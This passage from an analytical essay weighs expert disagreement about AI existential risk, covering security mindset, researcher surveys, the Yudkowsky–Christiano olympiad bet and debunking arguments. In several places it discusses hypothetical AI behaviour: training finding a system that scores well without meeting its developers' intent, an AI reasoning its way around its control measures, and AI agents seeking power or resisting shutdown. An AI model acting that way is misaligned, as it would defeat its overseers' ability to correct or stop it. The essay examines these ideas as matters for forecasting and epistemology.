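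A few historical cases can also be checked. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a well-known way of training AI to generate images, hadn't worked on the first try. Pope points out that, according to their inventor, they worked within a day. A commenter replied that the method was finicky and that, according to rumor, others had tried similar ideas and failed. This is only one case, but a fair record would have to include false alarms like it.

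In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc reviewed Yudkowsky's whole list four years after its publication. Lc agreed with most of the points but thought that events had fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected AI to be useful for research in close collaboration with people before it became dangerous. Lc also complained that Yudkowsky's arguments relied heavily on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", and that any more detailed intuitions behind his confidence "aren't really accessible to me". In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

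Yudkowsky's defenders replied to lc that many of the points are about systems much more capable than today's, so good behavior now doesn't refute them. If the defenders are right, nobody has been able to test those points yet, and the fact that they haven't been refuted isn't evidence of the critic's skill.

Someone who rejects ideas too readily can still be worth listening to. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, in *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's AGI Ruin*, thinks Yudkowsky has a real skill like the security mindset, and describes his job as "AI redteamer", someone who looks for the ways a system is most likely to fail. If a false alarm takes a week to check and a missed flaw could be fatal, a red-teamer should raise many alarms that turn out to be false. But listeners then shouldn't take each alarm to mean that failure is highly probable.

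### Does AI training have an adversary?

Pope doubts that skill in computer security helps much in judging AI. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, whereas swapping the steps of an encryption method usually ruins it. Larger networks are often more robust, but enlarging a secure system usually gives attackers more to exploit.

Pope also argues that the training process is not an adversary. Attackers will adapt to a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none, but training won't adapt to defeat an alignment technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time. He accepts that users may attack a finished AI, and that a hostile AI would itself be an adversary, but he thinks developers should aim never to create a hostile AI.

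A commenter replied that the AI, unlike the rest of the system, can reason about the measures meant to control it, and that those measures might stop working if it came to understand them. Pope answered that this describes an AI that is already misaligned, while he was talking about the process that determines whether it becomes misaligned.

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue contains a stronger reply. Coral says that "the optimization part" is what matters, and that an adversary is only one source of optimization. Suppose a program can receive 10^2,400 different inputs and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. Random inputs would almost certainly never trigger the fault, but a search for inputs with unusual effects might find it. Training also searches a vast number of possible AI systems for one that scores well. If a system can score well without doing what its developers want, training may find that system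 even without an adversary.

Pope and the commenter agreed that training isn't malicious but disagreed about how often it would produce a misaligned AI. The commenter thought an aligned AI was a narrow target that most ways of training would miss. Pope thought large models were getting much better at inferring what people intend from limited examples. Security mindset is a reason to look for a gap between the score used in training and what people intend, but researchers have to study training to find out how often that gap leads to a dangerous AI.

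The mindset does expose a weakness in Pope's suggestion to improve on 99% by training several AI systems and having them check one another. If three systems each have an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all three are is one in a million. But, as with Amber's seven keys, the failures may not be independent. If one mistaken assumption about training would make all three misaligned, the chance stays close to 1%.

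Pope adds that security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. A commenter on Pope's essay replied that teachers do need something like it, because they must choose examples carefully so that students learn the intended rule and not a similar one. The comparison doesn't settle much, since a child's values also depend on what children are disposed to learn.

### From a possible flaw to a probability

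A reader of Shimi's reconstruction of Yudkowsky's views argued that the danger from AI was a matter of basic security, because humanity has many weaknesses that a sufficiently capable AI could exploit. Shimi replied that the security mindset can't show that such an AI will exist, just as a security expert can't conclude from it alone that thieves will read passwords in people's minds.

Shimi thought the case for danger needed separate arguments, such as that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. He thought those arguments justify applying security mindset to AI, and that the reader had this backwards. The reader agreed that other concepts were necessary, but still thought that people without the mindset tend to assume an AI will do what humans want because humans built it. That may be true, and it is a good reason to question the assumption, but it doesn't show how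 likely the assumption is to be false.

Security experts often try to avoid needing to know how likely a failure is. In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Ed Felten discusses companies that put a made-up return address on their emails. They assumed that replies would go nowhere, but a stranger received them, and some contained bank statements. A clever person might have foreseen this, but a cautious person would have stopped relying on the assumption without working out how likely it was to fail.

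Yudkowsky applies the same principle to AI. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly, he answered that it "shouldn't be your job to guess" the speed, because a good design would be safe at any speed. This is sensible advice for an engineer whether the chance of very fast improvement is 1% or 90%. But a forecaster has to estimate that chance, because p(doom) can depend heavily on it.

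In the second dialogue, Coral eventually puts the odds against a careless drone company building a secure product at a million to one, and says good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one. The exact figures are invented, but she can support her pessimism by pointing to the many insecure products that companies with similar attitudes have released. Someone who gives similar odds against an AI safety plan has no such record of advanced AI systems to point to.

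## Machine-learning practitioners and alignment theorists as rival experts

Many of Yudkowsky's critics can appeal to experience of their own. Machine-learning practitioners, who design and train AI systems, often say that this work has taught them how such systems behave and fail. Alignment theorists answer that it can't teach anyone what far more capable systems will do. Both sides ask others to trust judgment that is hard to pass on, and people without either kind of experience have to decide whom to believe.

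### What each side claims to know

In May 2024 LeCun wrote on X that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people, researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the worry to demanding, in 1925, a way to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made air travel safe by building planes, studying what went wrong and improving the designs, and they couldn't have done most of that work before the planes existed. AI has become much more capable since 2024, but this argument doesn't depend on whether AI is smarter than a cat.

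The theorists think the failures that matter will appear only above some level of ability. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI with the intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. If he is right, engineers could work safely with weaker systems for years without encountering the fatal problem. He also thought people would have to handle the dangerous systems correctly on the first try. Airlines became safe partly because investigators could study crashes, but nobody would survive this kind of failure to study it.

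But if the theorists are right that today's systems provide no evidence about dangerous ones, they can't cite bad behavior in today's systems as support, and their forecast rests entirely on theory.

### What each group has practiced

Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work. People with interactional expertise can talk about that work as fluently as those who do it, because they have spent years among them. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, nine physicists compared his answers to technical questions with a specialist's. Seven couldn't tell which were his, and the other two took Collins for the specialist.

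LeCun has contributory expertise in building neural networks, and Yudkowsky has it in constructing arguments about idealized agents. Nobody has contributory expertise in controlling an AI that can outwit everyone, so there are no practitioners from whom others could learn the language. Both men are therefore extending what they know from a neighboring subject, and Kahneman and Klein found that this often works less well than experts think.

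In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined how much each group knows about the other's subject. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Of these, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, though it is the argument Hinton uses when he says that power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

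Field's respondents fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The table gives each group's average agreement with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
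| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups nearly agree about whether such drives will emerge, but disagree much more about whether people could switch the systems off. However, the safety group's answers come from about ten people at most, many of them from the same Cambridge fellowship program that supported the study.

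Field suggests that much of the skepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field gave respondents one of four short passages, some of which argued for the danger, and found no clear effect on their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

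Knowing the theorists' vocabulary also doesn't make someone right, because people can become fluent in the language of a community that is wrong about its subject. Hands-on experience doesn't settle the question either, since Hinton and LeCun both have it and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Some people belong to both groups. Christiano, an alignment theorist, helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback.

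### Which experts should a layperson trust?

Goldman, the philosopher who developed reliabilism, took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what independent judges think of their expertise, as shown by degrees and prizes, for example
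- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson who can't follow the arguments can still notice which expert keeps having an answer to the other's objections. Goldman thought this was some evidence of who knows more. But an expert whose grounds are tacit will do badly by that standard even if she is right, and it may favor a quick debater who doesn't know much. Hinton and LeCun, who are on opposite sides of the best-known disagreement, shared a Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, so prizes don't help a layperson choose between them. Interests, including financial ones, could bias either side.

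Counting how many experts hold each view looks more promising. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a survey from the summer of 2024, answered by 4,260 people who had published AI papers. They believe it is the largest survey of its kind, though only about 4% of those invited responded. Asked what one thing about AI most worried them, about 3% of respondents named existential risk and 11% named malicious use. Most (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

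AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an earlier survey, in which the group asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% on most versions of the question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean for one version was 16.2%. These results are compatible with the later survey's, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about criminals who are already misusing AI.

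O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but says they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The group also checked whether worried people had inflated the result by answering more often. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also suggests that the 5% owes little to expertise.

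Newer surveys show more alarm, but their questions are different. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction. Sandle's November article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could reasonably favor this with a p(doom) of either 5% or 50%.

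Goldman warned that agreement among many people may add little evidence. If a guru's followers would accept whatever he said, true or false, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. This applies equally to theorists who learned the subject from Yudkowsky's essays and to practitioners who picked up their colleagues' view that the danger is science fiction.

### The mathematics olympiad

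A track record is the only kind of evidence on Goldman's list that doesn't require an expert to state any reasons. In his example, a layperson who can't follow the astronomy can still check a predicted eclipse by looking up on the day. Someone with tacit knowledge of AI could earn trust in the same way. Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to find one prediction on which to compare themselves.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for high-school students. Under the terms in Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an AI built before the contest had to be able to win a gold medal under its time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano put the probability at no more than 8%, having doubled an earlier figure after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%,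 and when he didn't offer a higher number, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. They staked credibility rather than money on the outcome.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano accepted that the event had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports probabilities for the same achievement from the institute's 2022 tournament. The last column of the table divides each forecast by Christiano's, which gives the Bayes factor by which the gold medal favors that forecaster over him.

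| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Bayes factor against Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.3 |
| Christiano | 8% | 1 |
| Domain experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 |
| A reader who commented on Christiano's post | 30% | 3.8 |

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but only by a factor of two. A listener who had thought them equally likely to be the better guide would now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better one. That figure is too high if the question was a poor test of what they know. One reader suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much, since neither man had thought carefully about the question. He called it a test of his intuition about "a field I haven't ever worked in".

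Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With one more hard problem on the exam, the models would probably have missed gold. That result would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 1.1, because he had given failure a 92% probability and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

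The best forecast in the table is the most tacit one. When asked to explain, the reader who said 30% replied, "Not really, just an intuition that it will be easier than most think". The intuition was good, but if enough people post numbers under a forecast, some will be high, and nobody would have remembered this one if the models had failed.

### Yudkowsky's other predictions

Most of Yudkowsky's predictions in the 2021 conversations are harder to score. On September 14, Ngo asked him what impressive technology he expected companies to sell before AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that held impressively humanlike conversations. Millions of people were soon talking to AI companions, but he deserves little credit for this, because saying he "wouldn't be surprised" meant he would not have been wrong if they had never appeared.

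In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. Two months later he added that he had put this incautiously, and proposed saying instead that he "would not be the least bit surprised" or that he "would very tentatively guess" it. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now sells rides in several American cities, so both the original prediction and the tentative guess were wrong. No outcome could have refuted the statement that he would not be surprised. His doubt about the cars was mainly about regulators, since he thought anyone who could build human-level AI could also build a self-driving car.

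Yudkowsky's record on scaling up neural networks is mixed. He suspected that scaling up systems like GPT-3 wouldn't be enough to produce human-level AI. According to MIRI's summary of their debate, Christiano argued that developers already had essentially the right technology and needed to scale it steadily over the coming decades. Developers did keep scaling, but they also added new kinds of training to make models reason and act as agents, so the result partly supports both men. Yudkowsky also pointed out that GPT-3 had learned a wide range of tasks, whereas Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each. That counts in Yudkowsky's favor against Hanson, though he admitted that GPT-3 had generalized more than even he had argued it would.

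In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much, given his older predictions. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticized his later confidence that a small group might suddenly build a very powerful AI without much computing power. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and Garfinkel chose his examples to argue against deference, so they are not a fair sample of Yudkowsky's predictions.

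Even so, these cases make the olympiad result less impressive, because someone who always expects dramatic technology soon will be wrong about nanotechnology and right about the olympiad without having good judgment about either.

Practitioners have made confident mistakes about their own subject too. In early 2022 LeCun, who has spent most of his life studying what neural networks can learn, said on a podcast that a language model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

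### From capabilities to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared many more forecasts than these. By 2025 it could score 38 of its tournament's 172 questions. Domain experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the olympiad, domain experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

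The Institute also checked whether the more accurate people were more or less worried about existential risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither pessimists nor optimists can claim that the better short-term forecasters are on their side. This was a weak test, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It could have missed a connection between skill at forecasting AI and views about AI catastrophe. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

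Someone who keeps underestimating AI's abilities may also be underestimating its danger, because faster progress would leave less time to learn how to control the systems. Christiano wrote in advance that an olympiad gold might raise his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming power, from 30% to 50%. But LeCun could accept all these capability forecasts and still think people would keep control.

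Treating the olympiad as a test of judgment about catastrophe can shift a listener's estimate by several percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano's p(doom) as about 50%, and Yudkowsky has put his above 95%. A listener who averages 50% and 95% gets 72.5%. If she doubles Yudkowsky's weight because of the olympiad, she gets 80%. If she instead increases his weight by the factor of 1.05, she gets 73%. The smaller change is more sensible, because neither man derived his olympiad forecast from his views about extinction.

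Forecasters could choose questions closer to the dispute. Before a company tests a new model, practitioners and theorists could each estimate how likely it is to try to avoid being switched off, and how likely its operators are to stop it if it does. In Field's survey the groups differed much more about the off switch than about self-preservation, so the second question would probably be more useful for comparing their judgment. A theorist whose estimates were repeatedly more accurate would deserve more trust than one who had only predicted olympiad medals. But all the scores would come from systems that people survived testing, so they would not directly test the theorists' main claim, which is about systems that would kill everyone.

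## Arguments that explain away intuitions about AI risk

When people can't use predictions to settle whose judgment to trust, they often ask where the judgments came from. A skeptic says that pessimists have absorbed too much science fiction, and a pessimist says that executives overlook the danger because their income depends on doing so. Both are making debunking arguments, which try to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth.

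### The two premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. A certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
2. That process doesn't track the truth.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

The conclusion follows only if the person has no independent support for the belief. The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she realizes this, she has an undercutting defeater, which removes her reason for holding the belief without showing that it is false.

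The first premise is hard to establish. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Kahane points out that Marx also gave reasons for those views, and that critics still have to find flaws in those reasons. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the suspect cause leave no room for a process that tracks the truth. Suppose a researcher first worried about AI at fourteen, after watching a film about killer robots, and has since studied AI systems for ten years. To explain away her worry, a critic would have to show that she would be just as worried whatever she had learned in those ten years.

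The second premise can fail too, because a cause of a belief may also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers the baby is called Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. Similarly, when someone is told "you only fear AI because you work with it every day", that work may be a good source of evidence.

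### When an influence should worry someone

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when a discovery like this should make someone less confident in a belief.

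She imagines an experiment in which people read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. Half of them first watch a video with hidden cues that push them toward one reading of the data. You take part and find that reading convincing. Then the experimenters tell you about the cues, but not which group you were in. Everyone who saw the cues was convinced. If half of the others were convinced too, then two-thirds of the convinced people saw the cues, so you probably did.

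You can't reassure yourself that the data really are convincing and that you must have been in the lucky group, since that relies on the judgment you have reason to doubt. Under Vavova's rule, you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and your arguments for it, to think you are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that you must revise unless you can independently show that you are reliable. Nobody can show that they aren't a brain in a vat, so the stricter rule would leave people with hardly any beliefs.

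White thinks that influences like Cohen's are troubling only because they reveal disagreement. According to Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, White sees no more reason for self-doubt when opinions in a dispute follow people's backgrounds or interests than when they are scattered at random. Worsnip disagrees, because the pattern suggests that people on both sides reasoned their way to what suited them. Likewise, if people paid to build AI mostly found the danger remote and people paid to work on safety mostly found it serious, both groups would have some reason to wonder how far their jobs had shaped their views.

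### Why unstated grounds are more exposed

Kahane thinks debunking matters most when people have only intuition to rely on. Suppose two researchers both put p(doom) at 60% and learn that people in their social circle tend to push one another's estimates up. One has a written argument about how training shapes an AI system's goals. Her friends may have led her to it, but a stranger can still check whether it is sound. The other has only a strong sense of danger to support her estimate, and she can't tell by introspection how much of that sense is a response to AI systems and how much came from her friends.

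Under Vavova's rule, the second researcher may rely on her sense of danger without first proving it reliable. She needs to revise her view only if she has a specific reason for suspicion, such as the one about her friends. But if she has such a reason, she can't answer it by pointing to anything other than her sense of danger.

Unstated grounds also make the critic's job harder. If nobody can tell what produced her sense of danger, the claim that it came from her friends is partly a guess. Kahane calls some well-known historical explanations of moral beliefs "at best sketchy speculations", and many explanations of why people do or don't fear AI are no better. She could test the claim about her friends by moving away for six months and seeing whether her estimate falls even though she has learned nothing new. A fall would show that company affects her judgment, but not whether her old friends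 had made her too worried or her new neighbors were making her too complacent.

### Debunking high estimates

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere tries to explain why very high estimates make him uneasy. He puts the chance of doom at around 10% and thinks a probability of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes is "probably just incorrect".

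His main point is that people hear better-developed arguments for AI risk than against it. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and he thinks no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. Someone whose first reaction is that the danger is less than one in a million will usually work on something else. So skeptics' quick objections may have good answers, while the objections they would have found after years of work never get written.

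Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this with Christian theology. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded visitor may find that every common objection has a prepared reply. The forecaster adds that defenders of evolution had similar collections of replies to creationists, so having them doesn't show that a view is wrong. But the existence of such collections weakens the claim that a view must be right because its defenders keep winning debates.

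Sempere also suspects that social pressure makes people more worried about AI. He says people often become more worried when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the most worried people live. He thinks separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, true or false. He quotes a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. After leaving, the cofounder said that the center "always fetishized the end of the world" and tried to make participants scared of AI. This is one former insider's account. Sempere was also partly reacting to his own involvement with a rationality camp, an experience he doesn't necessarily expect to generalize.

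A pessimist could reply that people who move to the Bay Area may learn things that nobody has published. They could add that the imbalance in effort should matter less as a debate gets older, because the thousandth argument for danger is unlikely to be as important as the tenth, and anyone can now read the main arguments and look for mistakes. Finally, people who sincerely think the risk is 80% will write more about the dangers than about the reasons for hope. If a listener discounts them for that, but would take an even balance of arguments as a sign that they don't believe their own figure, they can't convince that listener.

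Other critics point to apocalyptic stories. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and a machine uprising is easy to picture, which can make it seem more likely than it is. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested some effects of such stories in three experiments. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines didn't distract them from the immediate harms. So dramatic stories don't necessarily displace people's other worries about AI. But reading a few headlines is very different from reading about doom for years, and we can learn little from these experiments about why some researchers give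 estimates of 90%.

Familiar stories can also lower an estimate. Someone who has seen a dozen films about evil robots may dismiss a serious argument because it reminds her of those films.

### Debunking low estimates

Worsnip's account of motivated reasoning applies most easily to low estimates of AI risk, although he doesn't discuss AI. He imagines a billionaire who studies the arguments and sincerely concludes, for reasons that aren't stupid, that income tax is theft. But people who want to reach a conclusion tend to look for evidence that favors it and judge opposing evidence more harshly, usually without noticing. The convenience of the billionaire's belief is therefore some evidence that he reasoned badly, and Worsnip concludes that it should make him less confident.

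Huang, who called Hinton's estimate unscientific, runs a company that sells the chips used to train AI. By Worsnip's argument, Huang has reason to doubt his own sense that the danger is small. He may still be right, and anybody can assess his objection that Hinton's figure has no scientific basis without knowing who raised it.

Suppose a safe system seems safe to an engineer with no stake in it 90% of the time, and a dangerous one seems safe to that engineer 30% of the time. For an executive who wants to launch the system, these figures are 95% and 80%.

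| Impression | Bayes factor for the engineer | Bayes factor for the executive |
|---|---|---|
| "This is safe" | 3 in favor of safety | 1.2 in favor of safety |
| "This is dangerous" | 7 in favor of danger | 4 in favor of danger |

The executive's feeling that all is well is nearly worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence of danger. If she felt alarmed, that would still be significant evidence, because alarm goes against what she wants. It would be weaker evidence if alarm were also convenient for her, for instance because it made the company's product sound powerful.

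Salaries can bias pessimists too. People who work on AI safety would have less funding and less important jobs if the danger turned out to be small. The former cofounder whom Sempere quotes thought that talk of the end of the world helped the organization feel important.

Another explanation of low estimates is the feeling that life will go on as normal, which Carlsmith came to distrust on the subject of AI risk. The feeling is usually right, because most days resemble the one before, so a critic has to argue that it fails for rare events like an AI catastrophe.

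Discomfort with the conclusion may also keep estimates low. Worsnip suggests that some people who oppose government intervention deny climate change to avoid choosing between two things they would hate. Someone who loves building AI could avoid a similar choice by deciding that it is safe. But a high estimate can also be comforting if it gives a person a cause and friends who share it.

### How a field can be worried with nobody reasoning badly

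Some debunking arguments don't depend on anyone being biased. Kahane cites an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked. Most philosophers think people's reluctance to plug in refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of them become philosophers, so philosophers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

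The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose many people look into the danger briefly, and their impressions of its probability are spread evenly from 0 to 50%. Only those above 40% are alarmed enough to make a career of working on the danger. Their average is then 45%, while the average for everyone who looked is 25%. If the people below 10% take jobs building AI, their average is 5%. The averages of the two professions would differ by a factor of nine even if neither group knew anything the other didn't.

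The field's average can also stay the same when outside opinion is very different. In the table below, impressions are spread evenly on each side of the 40% line, but the share of people above it varies.

| Share of people with an impression above 40% | Average in the field | Average for everyone who looked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 20.5% |
| 20% | 45% | 25% |
| 60% | 45% | 35% |

A researcher in the field therefore learns almost nothing about the danger from hearing that her colleagues' average estimate of catastrophe is 45%. She would learn more from knowing how many people looked into the danger and left the field.

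### Selection or evidence?

Pessimists can reply that people may join the field because they looked at more evidence. Most astronomers believe in black holes, and few people would say this is only because doubters chose other careers. If people who study AI risk become more worried as they learn more, the field's average estimate deserves more weight than the average among everyone who took a brief look.

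Researchers could separate these explanations by recruiting people at random, paying them to study AI risk for several months, and recording their estimates of the probability of catastrophe before and after. Some participants would study alone and others among people who are already worried.

| Main reason the field is worried | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Worried people choose to join | Little average change in either group |
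| The evidence is alarming | Estimates rise in both groups |
| Members influence one another | Estimates rise mainly among those who study with worried people |

The reading material would have to be balanced. Otherwise, a rise in both groups might only reflect the surplus of arguments that Sempere describes. One way to correct for that surplus is to pay capable skeptics to spend a year building the best case against the danger before the experiment begins.

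Existing studies fall well short of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how 89 people estimated the risk before and after a lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. Most of their worry predated the event, which suggests that worried people were more likely to come, though some may have been worried because they had already studied the subject. The study also had no comparison group of people who stayed at home, and the rise could reflect either good arguments or the mood in the room.

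The 25 attendees from universities didn't differ significantly from the 64 others, though groups this small could easily hide a real difference.

The surveys of researchers don't settle the question either. In Field's survey, researchers who were more familiar with a central safety argument were slightly more worried, but in the AI Impacts survey the median answer didn't vary with how much thought people had given the subject. Neither survey tracked whether people's views changed as they studied the subject over months.

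### What is left after both sides have been debunked

Kahane stresses that debunking is purely negative. Showing that a person has no good reason to believe something doesn't show that it is false, and people on both sides of a dispute may have bad reasons. If biases explain one forecaster's 80% and another's 1%, averaging them to get about 40% would be a mistake, because combining two unreliable estimates this way doesn't produce a reliable one.

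Suppose the first forecaster decides there is an even chance that her 80% came from her friends and not from evidence. She then needs to know what she would have believed without their influence. If the answer is 5%, her new estimate is halfway between 5% and 80%, or 42.5%. If it is 40%, her new estimate is 60%. She can't work out which starting figure is right just from knowing that her friends influenced her. If she has only another gut feeling to base it on, critics can ask where that came from too.

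Someone could debunk a moderate estimate in the same way as an estimate of 80%. Sempere, whose estimate is 10%, says he wants to give weight to his unease about high estimates, even apart from the reasons he gives for it. That unease partly reflects bad experiences with people who tried to persuade him, though his 10% may still be reasonable.

Debunking therefore most weakens estimates that rest on intuition alone, however high or low, and the reasonable response is often a wider range. It weakens arguments that other people can check much less. Questions about Hinton's motives don't change the strength of his argument that capable AI agents would seek power. But he says that his 10 to 20% is "just gut". If someone showed that his gut feeling came from an unreliable source, he would still have a reason to take the danger seriously, but no particular reason to prefer 15% to 5% or 40%.

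## What others may do with an estimate whose reasons they cannot see

A forecaster who can't explain her worry may still be right, and the people who hear her estimate have to decide what to do with it. Philosophers face a version of this problem, because they often still disagree after hearing all of each other's arguments.

### When the other side can say the same

Peter van Inwagen thinks free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whose ability he greatly respected, thought the two were compatible. In a 1996 essay, van Inwagen asked how he could be justified in keeping his view. His best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked. He thought he couldn't communicate it, because Lewis had understood everything he said and still disagreed.

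The philosopher Richard Feldman replied that the other side can say the same. Suppose two people with equally good eyesight look at a courtyard. One seems to see the dean there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, but each knows that the other's is just as vivid. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgment.

Unlike van Inwagen, who accepted that Lewis had understood him, Yudkowsky thought Ngo hadn't yet grasped the idea and needed exercises. If Yudkowsky was right, he and Ngo weren't like the people at the window, because he had seen something Ngo hadn't looked at. But Ngo had done some studying of his own, and it had made him less worried about a sudden leap in AI's abilities. A listener who can't assess either man's studying can't tell whose should count for more.

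In a 2010 essay on disagreement, Ernest Sosa doubted that people can usually disclose all their reasons. Someone's view of a complicated subject depends on years of reading and experience that she has mostly forgotten but that still affect what she finds plausible. So two people can't assume they have the same evidence, even after arguing for a week. This gives a forecaster a partial reply to Feldman, because she needn't treat everyone who has heard her arguments as equally informed. It helps her listeners less, since LeCun must have undisclosed reasons for his optimism too.

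### When a bare number is enough

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same estimate of a probability if they started with the same probabilities, updated them by conditioning on what they learned, and have common knowledge of their current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The result holds even if they never exchange reasons. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that people can reach this agreement by telling each other their estimates, updating, and repeating this until the estimates match.

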